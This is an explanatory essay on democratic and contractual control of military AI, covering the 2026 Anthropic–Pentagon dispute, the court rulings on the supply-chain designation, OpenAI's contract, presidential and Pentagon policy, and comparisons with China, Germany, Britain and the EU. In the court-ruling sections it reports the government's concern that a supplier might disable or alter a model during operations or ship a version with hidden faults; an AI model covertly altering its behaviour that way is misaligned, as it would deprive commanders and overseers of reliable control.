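By January 2026, Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the undisputed facts in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these restrictions were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The restrictions had caused little trouble, and the Pentagon's security agency had cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months.

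During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. It wanted an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a supplier's AI for anything the law allows, whatever the supplier's own policy. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put such a clause in every contract for AI services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that the order allowed 180 days for this and that the government's central purchasing agency later proposed a similar rule for civilian departments.

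A limit to "lawful" uses is less firm than it sounds, because an agency usually decides for itself, at least at first, what the law allows. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it didn't think this ruling applied to location data it bought from commercial sellers. Its staff had searched such data about Americans five times in two and a half years. With AI, an agency relying on the same legal view could search the records of everyone in the data every day.

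Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to fight without human supervision, given the harm a mistake could cause. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables things that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic's opinion should count for more on the reliability of its own product than on gaps in the law, which a company knows no better than anyone else.

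### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns understandable and praised Claude's abilities, but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise government systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to meet defence needs, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

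Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In its preliminary ruling, the Northern District of California (2026) pointed out that this would exclude a defence contractor that only used Claude for its customer service chatbot.

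The formal determination followed on 3 March. It rested on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Michael, who wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "we are very close here". In April the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model. Officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to have done either. They may still have feared that the company would one day refuse something they needed, which is a more ordinary problem with a supplier.

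### OpenAI's agreement and its amendment

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's post. It published only part of the wording, which Tillipman examined. The agreement allowed any lawful use and referred to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance, intelligence and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said these references fixed the rules "as they exist today", so a later change in policy wouldn't loosen the contract.

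Hundreds of employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and some users boycotted ChatGPT. By 2 March OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use its services.

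Public protest therefore changed a military contract in three days, far faster than an election or a lawsuit could have. But the word "intentionally" may leave a large gap. The intelligence office with the ranking software wants to find foreign spies. If most of the people the software wrongly flags are Americans, the office can say it never intended to watch them. Tillipman suggests defining domestic surveillance to include such foreseeable side effects, or at least requiring special procedures when they occur.

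The amendment also depends on how the Pentagon interprets the law. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that would apply even if the government considered the use legal. OpenAI's published wording covers the same subjects but leaves most of the interpretation to the Pentagon.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March. The older statute, section 3252 of the law on the armed forces, arose from Congress's concern in 2010 about attacks through the global electronics trade. The newer one is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

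| | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Similar acts, and also "manipulate" a product |
| Which court ruled | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation lawful by 2–1, 25 September |

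In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. In August she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects, and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition in section 3252, and that the statute didn't let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude.

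Much of her reasoning concerned how the software works. Once the Pentagon installs a version of Claude, Anthropic can't change it, switch it off or read what users type. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it first. The government initially warned of a shutdown during an operation, but later argued that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden faults. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings are opaque.

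The D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main passages. The majority held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court thought the lack of a remote off switch wasn't decisive, because Anthropic shapes each new version's behaviour through training and the Pentagon can't keep using an old version forever.

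The judges also accepted that the Pentagon had some grounds for concern. In January an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to media reports in the case file, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood. According to the California judgment, Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

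Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the Act covers deliberate, deceptive subversion, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that the next supplier would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

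The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. But the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. The majority thought the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, while Judge Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic. Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing its contracts, so the refusal must have mattered. But Michael wrote in his memo that the risk rose when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which supports Judge Lin's view. The refusal probably started the dispute, and the publicity made the punishment harsher.

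Henderson's warning about the next supplier seems well founded. Every company that trains a language model shapes what the model will do, and many train it to refuse some requests. If that counts as a supply chain risk whatever the motive, the secretary has wide freedom to choose which supplier to exclude. Anthropic argued something similar when it asked for a rehearing on 13 October, saying that the ruling gave him "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described the threats it had in mind.

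The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under the 2018 Act stands, while Judge Lin's judgment blocks the section 3252 designation, the wider federal ban and the order to contractors.

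Even a complete victory for Anthropic would come too late to matter much to the Pentagon, which had already moved most of its Claude work to other suppliers. In April the D.C. Circuit had declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a war.

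The lawsuits were about how the government may treat a supplier that says no, so they also did little to settle what the military may do with AI. Neither court had to decide whether the Pentagon may run AI on millions of Americans' location records or let a machine choose whom to kill.

### The case against regulation by contract

Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, thinks all this shows a deeper problem. Many of the rules on military AI are now in deals between the Pentagon and individual companies. The parties sign these deals without public debate and can rewrite them whenever they like, and the deals bind nobody else. She wrote in March, before any of the rulings, but nothing in them weakens her argument.

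A supplier that thinks the Pentagon has broken a limit has few remedies. Under an ordinary federal contract, it must usually keep working while it pursues a claim, and if it wins, it normally gets money. Suppose the supplier of the intelligence office's ranking software objected to its use on Americans and the dispute took 18 months. By then, the software would have put 15,600 people on the office's weekly lists, and paying the supplier would not help the more than 14,000 of them who were innocent.

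Other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, don't guarantee even that remedy. The usual law on contract disputes doesn't apply to them, so a supplier has only the rights it negotiated. If a model reaches the military inside another company's product, as Claude did in Palantir's Maven, the limits on its use may be in a private contract between the two companies.

The supplier can also try to end the contract, but by then the use it objects to has already happened, and leaving would end the acceptable uses too. The government may not let the supplier leave. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that officials would have used government powers to keep Claude running if Anthropic had tried to withdraw it before the military had a replacement.

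Technical controls such as filters can block a forbidden request before the model answers. OpenAI says it keeps its models for the Pentagon on its own cloud systems, runs software that checks how people use them, and involves staff with security clearances. But if a filter blocks something the Pentagon considers lawful, the two sides still have to settle whose rule prevails, and Hegseth's January order favours models without such constraints. Altman told employees he hoped good models would persuade the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He expected at least one competitor to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

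Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to answer these questions instead. A statute would bind every agency and supplier it covers, including companies that would otherwise have accepted any terms. But it would take much longer to write than OpenAI's amendment did, and it might become outdated as technology changes. These drawbacks are good reasons to put only a few basic limits in law and leave technical details to contracts, but they don't justify leaving the basic limits to whichever company is negotiating.

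### The June memorandum

Executive orders can set rules for every agency at once. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump directed the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and buy it from several suppliers. The agencies must use contract clauses or other means to stop suppliers from disabling or altering systems without approval. Where other law allows, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers, but the memorandum doesn't require a report to Congress.

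The memorandum forbids agencies from using AI to censor free speech or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and from building ideological bias into it. The surveillance rule adds little, since unlawful surveillance was already prohibited. The memorandum still permits surveillance that agency lawyers consider legal, which in the Defense Intelligence Agency's view includes searching purchased location data. EPIC says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. However, the memorandum does make commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting those rights, which could matter if their superiors wanted to punish a violation.

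The memorandum leaves most of the details to others. Officials had 90 days to write a policy for AI in national security systems and 120 days to propose standard ways to test these systems. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies "to the extent appropriate". The memorandum sets no minimum accuracy for targeting systems and no limit on how many innocent people a surveillance system may flag.

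The memorandum's final section states that it creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. This wording is standard, but it means that someone the software wrongly picked out couldn't sue over a breach of the memorandum alone. A president can also replace the memorandum by signing a new one, as Trump did with Biden's 2024 policy.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The memorandum gave Hegseth until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and required him to review it every year. A week after the memorandum appeared, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) warned that the update could radically change the American approach.

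The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The 2023 version doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires realistic testing. Senior officials must also approve many of them before development and again before the military uses them. The deputy secretary can waive this approval when the military need is urgent, and some weapons are exempt from it, such as those that defend bases and ships from sudden attack.

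Its requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" is also looser than many people would expect. According to the Congressional Research Service, it doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander could send armed drones over a ten-kilometre square for two hours, programmed to attack any tank they find. The commander would have judged when, where and why to use force, but nobody would have looked at each target. Whether this is acceptable depends greatly on what else could be in the square. In an empty desert, the commander may know enough in advance, but near a town, a tractor or a school bus could arrive after the drones do.

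This explains why a contract that merely refers to Pentagon policy may allow more than the public thinks. OpenAI says its contract locks in the rules as they stood in February 2026. If so, a weaker directive wouldn't weaken that contract, although the Pentagon could ask for a new contract.

Congress has some influence over the directive. The defence law for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to it within 30 days of making the change. The committees can then object, but Congress can't block the change without passing another law.

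### What Congress has put into law

A statute can outlast a president's policy, as the rules on AI and nuclear weapons show. Biden's 2024 framework forbade agencies to remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The June memorandum rescinded the policy behind that framework and "associated guidance". But Congress had already stated in the defence law for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires human action. President Trump can't repeal that provision alone, though it is only a statement of policy, with no penalty for ignoring it.

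The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 again addresses nuclear launch, and also covers human judgment over the use of force and records of AI incidents. A statutory rule on human judgment would stop a later secretary from weakening the requirement by rewriting the directive. Its value would depend on the wording, since "appropriate" would leave as much room for interpretation in a statute as it does in the directive. Records could help even without a strict rule. If the Pentagon had been required to record each serious AI incident and show Congress the record, legislators could have asked about the school in Minab with the relevant dates and warnings in front of them.

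None of this was law in early December. When the two houses merge their bills, they can drop any provision that only one of them wants.

Congress has come closer to a rule on surveillance. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199 for the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying much of the personal data they would otherwise need a court order to get. The Senate never voted on it. The Biden administration opposed the bill, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still have bought the same data. A better answer to foreign purchases would be to restrict the sale itself. A Chinese agency that buys Americans' location records is a real danger, and American agencies don't reduce it by buying the records too.

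The way Congress enforces a limit matters as much as its wording. If Congress forbids spending on a particular use, officials who knowingly break the ban risk criminal prosecution under the Antideficiency Act, which bars spending that Congress has not authorised. Prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case, but the threat gives agency lawyers a strong reason to reject a forbidden use in advance. A limit on surveillance that depends on lawsuits is weaker when the surveillance is secret, as the *Clapper* case showed.

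### Should a supplier be able to refuse?

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the Washington case. Its statement, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that officials answerable to the President and the public must make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk to operations even if it means no harm. Thayer, who wrote the institute's brief, says in *In Claude We Trust?* (2026) that setting the terms of war is a job for the federal government, "including Congress".

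There are good reasons not to let companies decide what the military may use AI for. Voters can't remove a company's chief executive, who may confuse the public interest with the company's reputation or his own politics. A firm that refuses to support mass surveillance could later refuse to help defend an ally. In 2022 Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink, his satellite internet service, to Crimea for an attack on Russian warships. He said he didn't want his company to be complicit in a major act of war. He may have been right about the danger, but neither Ukrainians nor Americans had elected him to make a decision that could have affected the course of the war.

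Anthropic's supporters reply that it never tried to command the military. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* points out that the restrictions were in the original contract and that the Pentagon was free to sign with another company. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. Many people with government experience agreed at least that the punishment went too far. Retired senior officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

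A government can look elsewhere when a company declines to sell it a service. But if a supplier could switch off a targeting system during a battle, soldiers might die because of a decision they couldn't foresee, so the Pentagon can reasonably insist that no supplier has that power. The California court found that Anthropic didn't have it, so the government could have accepted a contract with two exclusions and still had a reliable system.

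Hegseth ordered the "any lawful use" clause in a memo, and Congress never voted for it. An official who wants the clause can claim that the public chose it only through a long chain of delegation. The UnPopulist's *Trump Wants to Destroy Anthropic Because It Is Doing Congress' Job* makes the point in its title. While Congress has set no clear rule, a company that resists the clause by refusing to take part isn't overriding any decision by legislators.

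The stronger objection to relying on suppliers is that they are unreliable, because they can change their policies without anyone else's consent. Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of employees protested, and promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Other companies took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped the promise. OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in January 2024.

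Competition weakens refusals too. If four suppliers each have a 70% chance of refusing a particular use and decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is about 24%. With eight suppliers, it falls to about 6%. The June memorandum's requirement to buy from several companies is reasonable protection against a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but it also makes finding one that will agree much easier. In practice, companies don't decide independently. A public refusal may encourage others to refuse, as the open letter hoped, or the punishment that follows may frighten them into agreeing.

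When countries are rivals, a company has a stronger case for refusing some uses of AI than others. If an American company declines to supply autonomous weapons and a Chinese company supplies them, American soldiers may face a better-armed enemy. Anthropic's reliability argument still applies, because a weapon that picks the wrong targets is of limited use to anyone. Mass surveillance of Americans brings much less advantage over a rival. It might catch some foreign spies, but China's surveillance of its own people gives the United States little reason to do the same. A company that refuses to help with domestic surveillance therefore protects citizens with fairly little loss of national power.

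Anthropic's refusal didn't stop the Pentagon from getting AI on the terms it wanted, but it did make those terms public. If the company had signed quietly, few people outside the government would have heard of "any lawful use", and legislators would have had less reason to ask what it covered. Congress could get the same benefit more reliably by requiring the Pentagon to report, in confidence if necessary, whenever a supplier objects to a use of its AI. This wouldn't give companies a veto, but a company that lost the argument with the Pentagon could still take its objection to legislators, whom voters can remove.

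## How does public control differ between countries?

In the United States, public control of AI purchases depends largely on Congress. Germany's parliament votes on each large defence contract before the ministry signs it. Britain's parliament relies on a small committee with access to secrets and on auditors, who mostly review purchases after they are made. Chinese citizens can't vote out the officials who decide what the army or the police buy.

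### How many supporters a leader needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow tried to explain why some governments look after their people and others don't. Their selectorate theory distinguishes two groups. The selectorate is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy the coalition may be close to half the voters, but in a military dictatorship it may be a few dozen officers.

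A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for the coalition. Suppose an AI system that protects people from cyberattacks costs $1 billion and is worth $50 to each citizen. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the leader could give each of them $1 million instead, and they would much prefer the cash. If it has 30 million members, each would get only $33, so they would rather have the protection. Members prefer the protection once the coalition has more than 20 million people, because each person's share of the cash is then less than $50.

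*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002) shows that the size of the selectorate matters too. A challenger who takes power may drop the supporters who helped. If the new leader needs 1,000 people and can pick them from a selectorate of 10 million, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the coalition. Supporters facing those odds stay loyal to the current leader for a modest reward, and that leader can keep the rest of the money. Where the coalition is half the selectorate, the chance is 1 in 2, and the leader has to work much harder to keep their loyalty.

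The theory wasn't written about AI, but it is easy to extend. A leader with a small coalition should want AI that warns of plots and protests, and should steer the contracts to friends. A leader with a large coalition should want AI that makes most voters safer or richer, but even that leader has little reason to protect small groups. The intelligence office's ranking software picks out 9,000 or more innocent people each year, too few for any national leader to need their support.

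Elections that reduce agency loss may also add to the cost of rivalry. In a 1999 article, the same four researchers argued that leaders with large coalitions try harder to win their wars, because they can't use private rewards to keep their supporters after a defeat. An elected leader, who needs a large coalition, might therefore order more targeting software than a dictator would.

The main criticism of the theory concerns its evidence. Countries with large coalitions are usually democratic in other ways as well, with a free press and independent courts, so it is hard to tell which of these produces the public goods. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, object to how the original tests dealt with this. Suppose the truth is

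public goods = α · C + β · D

where *C* is coalition size and *D* is democracy. The original tests first removed from *D* whatever *C* could predict, and controlled only for the remainder. If *D* rises by *c* for each unit of *C*, this method credits coalition size with α + βc instead of α. With α = 0, β = 2 and *c* = 0.8, coalition size does nothing at all, yet the test reports an effect of 1.6. Leaving democracy out of the test altogether would give the same wrong answer.

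The theory's creators accepted this criticism of their method, ran new tests with other controls, and reported that coalition size still predicted public goods. The dispute is hard to settle, partly because their measure of coalition size uses some of the same ratings as a standard index of democracy.

The theory is also hard to apply to dictatorships. Gallagher and Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) that it is unclear who belongs to the selectorate or the coalition where formal rules don't decide who takes power. The Chinese Communist Party has about 100 million members, but hardly any of them have a say in who leads it. The coalition could be the two dozen members of the Politburo, a few hundred senior officials and generals, or some group that outsiders can't identify. The prediction that such a government will watch its own people closely still holds, since any of these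 groups is tiny compared with 1.4 billion citizens.

### How China's army and police buy AI

China's Communist Party controls the army through its Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. The national legislature approves the defence budget every year and has never rejected one. Yet for many of its purchases, the army publishes requests for proposals, takes bids from companies and universities, and announces the winners.

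Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have used these notices to study what the army wants. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests from 2023 and 2024. They covered command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, much like the Pentagon's purchases. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) looked at who won 2,857 AI-related contracts in the same two years. State-owned defence groups remain important suppliers, but private companies and civilian universities won many of the contracts, which is the aim of the "military-civil fusion" policy.

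Both studies miss whatever the Chinese army buys in secret, which probably includes its most sensitive AI. Even so, the army's public notices give outsiders a fair idea of the tasks it has in mind, which is more than the Pentagon has offered about its drone group. But the army publishes these notices to find suppliers, not to invite comment. Citizens who object to one cannot vote out the officials responsible, and they take a risk by complaining.

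China's leadership checks its officials for its own reasons, since an autocrat loses money to dishonest officials just as voters do. In July 2023 the army's Equipment Development Department publicly asked for tips about corruption in purchases going back to October 2017. Li Shangfu, who had run the department for most of that time, lost his job as defence minister three months later, and the party expelled him in 2024 for taking and paying bribes. Catching corrupt officials may get the army better weapons, but it gives the public no say in what the weapons are for.

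Local police in China buy AI through the ordinary government procurement system, which publishes its contracts, including the facial recognition order from Heilongjiang. Because there are so many contracts, with dates and places, researchers can test what makes the police buy AI.

### What unrest does to police purchases, and the reverse

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked in *AI-tocracy* whether local protests lead Chinese police to buy facial recognition, and whether the technology then reduces protest. They found 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 in GDELT, a database of events from news reports around the world. They matched these by place and date with the government contracts from the earlier study of commercial software. MIT News has a plain summary of the work.

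Police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in the same area, and more of the high-resolution cameras it needs. That alone doesn't show that the unrest caused the purchases, since a fast-growing city might have more protests and more of every kind of police equipment. The study therefore compared each area with itself over time, after allowing for national trends. It also used the weather, which affects how likely people are to gather in the street but gives police no other reason to buy software. If purchases rise after unrest that the weather helped bring about, the unrest is probably the cause.

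The second step, from purchases to later protest, is harder, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison might even make the cameras look as if they cause protests. The researchers again turned to the weather and asked whether conditions that usually bring people out did so less in areas that had already bought a lot of facial recognition. In outline, they estimated

unrest = β₁ · weather + β₂ · (weather × earlier AI purchases) + local and national effects

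where "weather" measures how far conditions favour protest. A negative β₂ means that good protest weather produces less protest where the police have more AI, and this is what they found. In an invented example, a fine week might raise the chance of a protest from 10% to 14% in a city with little facial recognition, but only from 10% to 11% in a city with plenty.

The first result is more secure because it relies on the weather, which nobody chooses. The second relies on how much AI cities choose to buy, and heavy buyers may also have more police officers or informers. The researchers allowed for differences in wealth, among other things, but they can't have measured everything a police force does. They also counted protests from news reports, which is a problem because a city that is good at preventing protests may also be good at keeping them out of the news.

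If the second result is right, the purchases weaken protest, one of the few ways Chinese citizens can make themselves heard. In *Regularizing Rioting* (2013), Peter Lorentzen argued that China's central government tolerates small local protests partly because they reveal which local officials are corrupt or incompetent. Complaints to Congress serve some of the same purpose in America. Facial recognition that stops people protesting about a stolen pension fund protects the official who stole it and also leaves the central government less well informed.

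The contracts also helped the suppliers, as the earlier study had found, and Beraja and colleagues add that these firms exported more. So the police get a tool of control and the industry grows, which fits what selectorate theory predicts for a government that relies on a small coalition. But police in democracies buy facial recognition too, and the study doesn't include a democracy for comparison, so it can't show how much of the buying is due to the type of government.

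### The German vote on each large contract

German law gives the legislature an unusually direct role in defence purchases. The defence ministry needs approval from the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house, before it signs any contract worth more than €25 million. The limit dates from the early 1980s, when it was 50 million marks, almost the same sum. If it had risen by 2% a year to match inflation, it would now be about €61 million.

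The committee still uses the lower figure. On 4 November 2026 it had seven new submissions on its agenda, according to CPM Defence Network's *Bundeswehr* (2026). It approved six, and the seventh, for anti-tank missiles, was removed without explanation. Großwald's *Germany's Defence Procurement* (2026), a specialist newsletter's running record, puts the year's total at 68 by that date. The 2025 total was 103, worth more than €83.5 billion. Defensemirror.com's *Germany Clears New Assault Rifles, F-35 Missiles, Drones, Heavy Transport Procurement* (2025) lists AI-based surveillance systems in one package the committee approved.

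The clearest AI case is Germany's purchase of attack drones in February 2026. The drones circle an area while AI searches the sensor data for targets and proposes them to a human operator. If the operator agrees, the drone dives into the target and explodes. *Tagesordnung 30. Sitzung* (2026), a Bundestag committee's agenda for 25 February, lists the two drone contracts as items 10 and 11 of 25, between extra money for satellites and an order for thermal cameras.

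| | Helsing (HX-2) | Stark Defence (Virtus) |
|---|---|---|
| Most the original contract allowed | €1.46 billion | €2.86 billion |
| Committee's cap | €1 billion | €1 billion |
| First order | €268 million | €268 million |
| Drones in the first order | 4,300 | 2,200 |
| Trials in October 2025 | All 17 flights successful | Missed in all 4 attempts |

Germany's defence ministry wanted authority to spend about €4.3 billion on attack drones, but a parliamentary committee cut this by more than half. The lawmakers' proposal warned of "billions in de facto budget commitments over a long period of time", according to a Reuters report cited by DroneXL (2026). Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the ministry must return to parliament before it orders more. Lawmakers also required progress reports. The government can cancel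 the order if a drone fails its qualification tests, according to Defense News' *Once reluctant Germany goes big on one way attack drones* (2026).

The governing parties, not the opposition, supplied the votes for this. *Germany news* (2026), Connor and Shelton's live report for DW, notes that the Greens and the Left criticised the deal. In a parliamentary system the government normally has a majority on every committee, so a check like this works only if the governing parties' own members are willing to use it. In this case they were willing, at a time when almost everyone in the coalition wanted more drones quickly.

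Whether Stark's drones work seems a more important question than who owns the company, but much of the public argument was about Peter Thiel, an American investor and supporter of President Trump who owns less than 10% of it. Stark's drones had missed every target in the trials, yet the company received the same first order as Helsing. "We want to treat everybody equally," the Social Democrat Andreas Schwarz told Defense News. Equal orders keep two suppliers in competition, and the cancellation clause limits the damage if one fails. The reported conditions cover only money, progress and testing. None sets how certain the software must be that it has found a tank before it proposes the target to an operator with a few seconds to decide.

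The committee also doesn't vote on cheap software. A program for ranking suspects might cost €5 million, far below the limit. A separate confidential panel handles the budgets of the German intelligence services. The number of submissions is also a problem. In July the committee cleared 16 of them, worth more than €9.5 billion, in one sitting. It still catches some problems, and in April it held up an order for fuel containers after the unit price had risen by 105%.

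### How Britain looks at secret purchases

The British parliament approves defence spending in very large blocks and has no vote on individual contracts. At the end of 2025 the Ministry of Defence gave Palantir a data analysis contract worth about £240 million without a competition, and no committee had to approve it first.

The Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the UK's intelligence work. Its nine members come from both houses of Parliament, which appoint them from the Prime Minister's nominees. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, it can examine the spending, administration, policy and operations of the three main intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. An agreement with the Prime Minister extends its work to some other bodies, including the military's Defence Intelligence. If GCHQ bought software to rank suspects, the committee could ask what the software was for, how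 often it was wrong and what happened to the people it picked out.

The committee may not get an answer. Ministers can withhold sensitive information, and the committee can normally examine an operation only after it has ended. The Prime Minister can remove passages from its reports and has some control over when they are published. The committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he did not clear it until after the December election, and it was published in July 2020. American officials' reported plan to withhold the findings on the Minab school until after the midterms closely resembles this delay.

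The committee mostly cannot examine military targeting. In August 2015 a British drone killed Reyaad Khan, a British member of Islamic State, in Syria. The committee investigated the intelligence that had made him a target, but the government treated the strike itself as a military matter that the committee had no right to examine. In its 2017 report, the committee complained that it had not seen the papers on which ministers based their decision. If software connects intelligence to weapons, as the planned digital targeting web would, the committee could examine the data the software uses but perhaps not the strikes that result. The House of Commons Defence Committee can question ministers about strikes, but it has no comparable right to see secret material.

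The National Audit Office covers much more of the government, including the Ministry of Defence. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons whom ministers can't dismiss, and the law gives its staff access to the documents they need. They can report on whether a department spent money economically, efficiently and effectively. They also audit the intelligence agencies, though the public sees very little of the results.

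But the National Audit Act 1983 forbids the auditors to question the merits of a policy's objectives. They could tell Parliament that the targeting web was two years late or connected only half the sensors it should, but not that Britain would be better off without faster targeting. A harmful system could get a good report if it was cheap and on time. The restriction is sensible for unelected auditors, but it leaves the choice of objective to ministers and to whichever MPs know enough to challenge them.

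### The military exemption in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for many others. High-risk systems, for example, must have human oversight and keep records. Article 2(3) exempts AI supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by government agencies or private contractors.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. The Act doesn't apply to the intelligence office's ranking software if it is used only to find foreign spies, but if the police borrow the software to find burglars, that use must meet the Act's requirements. A company that sells one product to both armies and hospitals must also follow the Act, although an army that uses the product purely for defence need not.

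Supporters of the exemption rely first on the EU treaties, under which national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. The Act's preamble adds that international law is a more suitable framework for weapons and military operations. There are also practical reasons for the exemption. The Act works largely through rules for products sold in a common market, and few governments want to describe a missile's guidance software to a market regulator. An army at war might also have to change its software at short notice.

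The objection to this exemption is that no comparable controls cover the uses it leaves out. Each government largely decides for itself what counts as national security, and some have stretched the term. In Poland and Hungary, government agencies used the Pegasus spyware against opposition politicians or journalists. The European Commission's original proposal in 2021 exempted only military uses. The member states' governments, which would have had to follow the rules, helped to exempt themselves by adding national security during the negotiations.

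The treaty argument is a strong reason for the EU not to write these rules, since it can't simply take over its members' spy agencies, but it doesn't excuse national parliaments from writing them. Other law still applies. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had lacked adequate safeguards. That case took almost eight years and began only because Edward Snowden had leaked the documents. The case for an exemption seems fairly good for weapons, but it is much weaker for surveillance of a country's own residents, because secrecy already makes abuse hard to discover and the people at risk are the ones the government is supposed to protect.

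### Do less accountable rivals lead democracies to loosen their checks?

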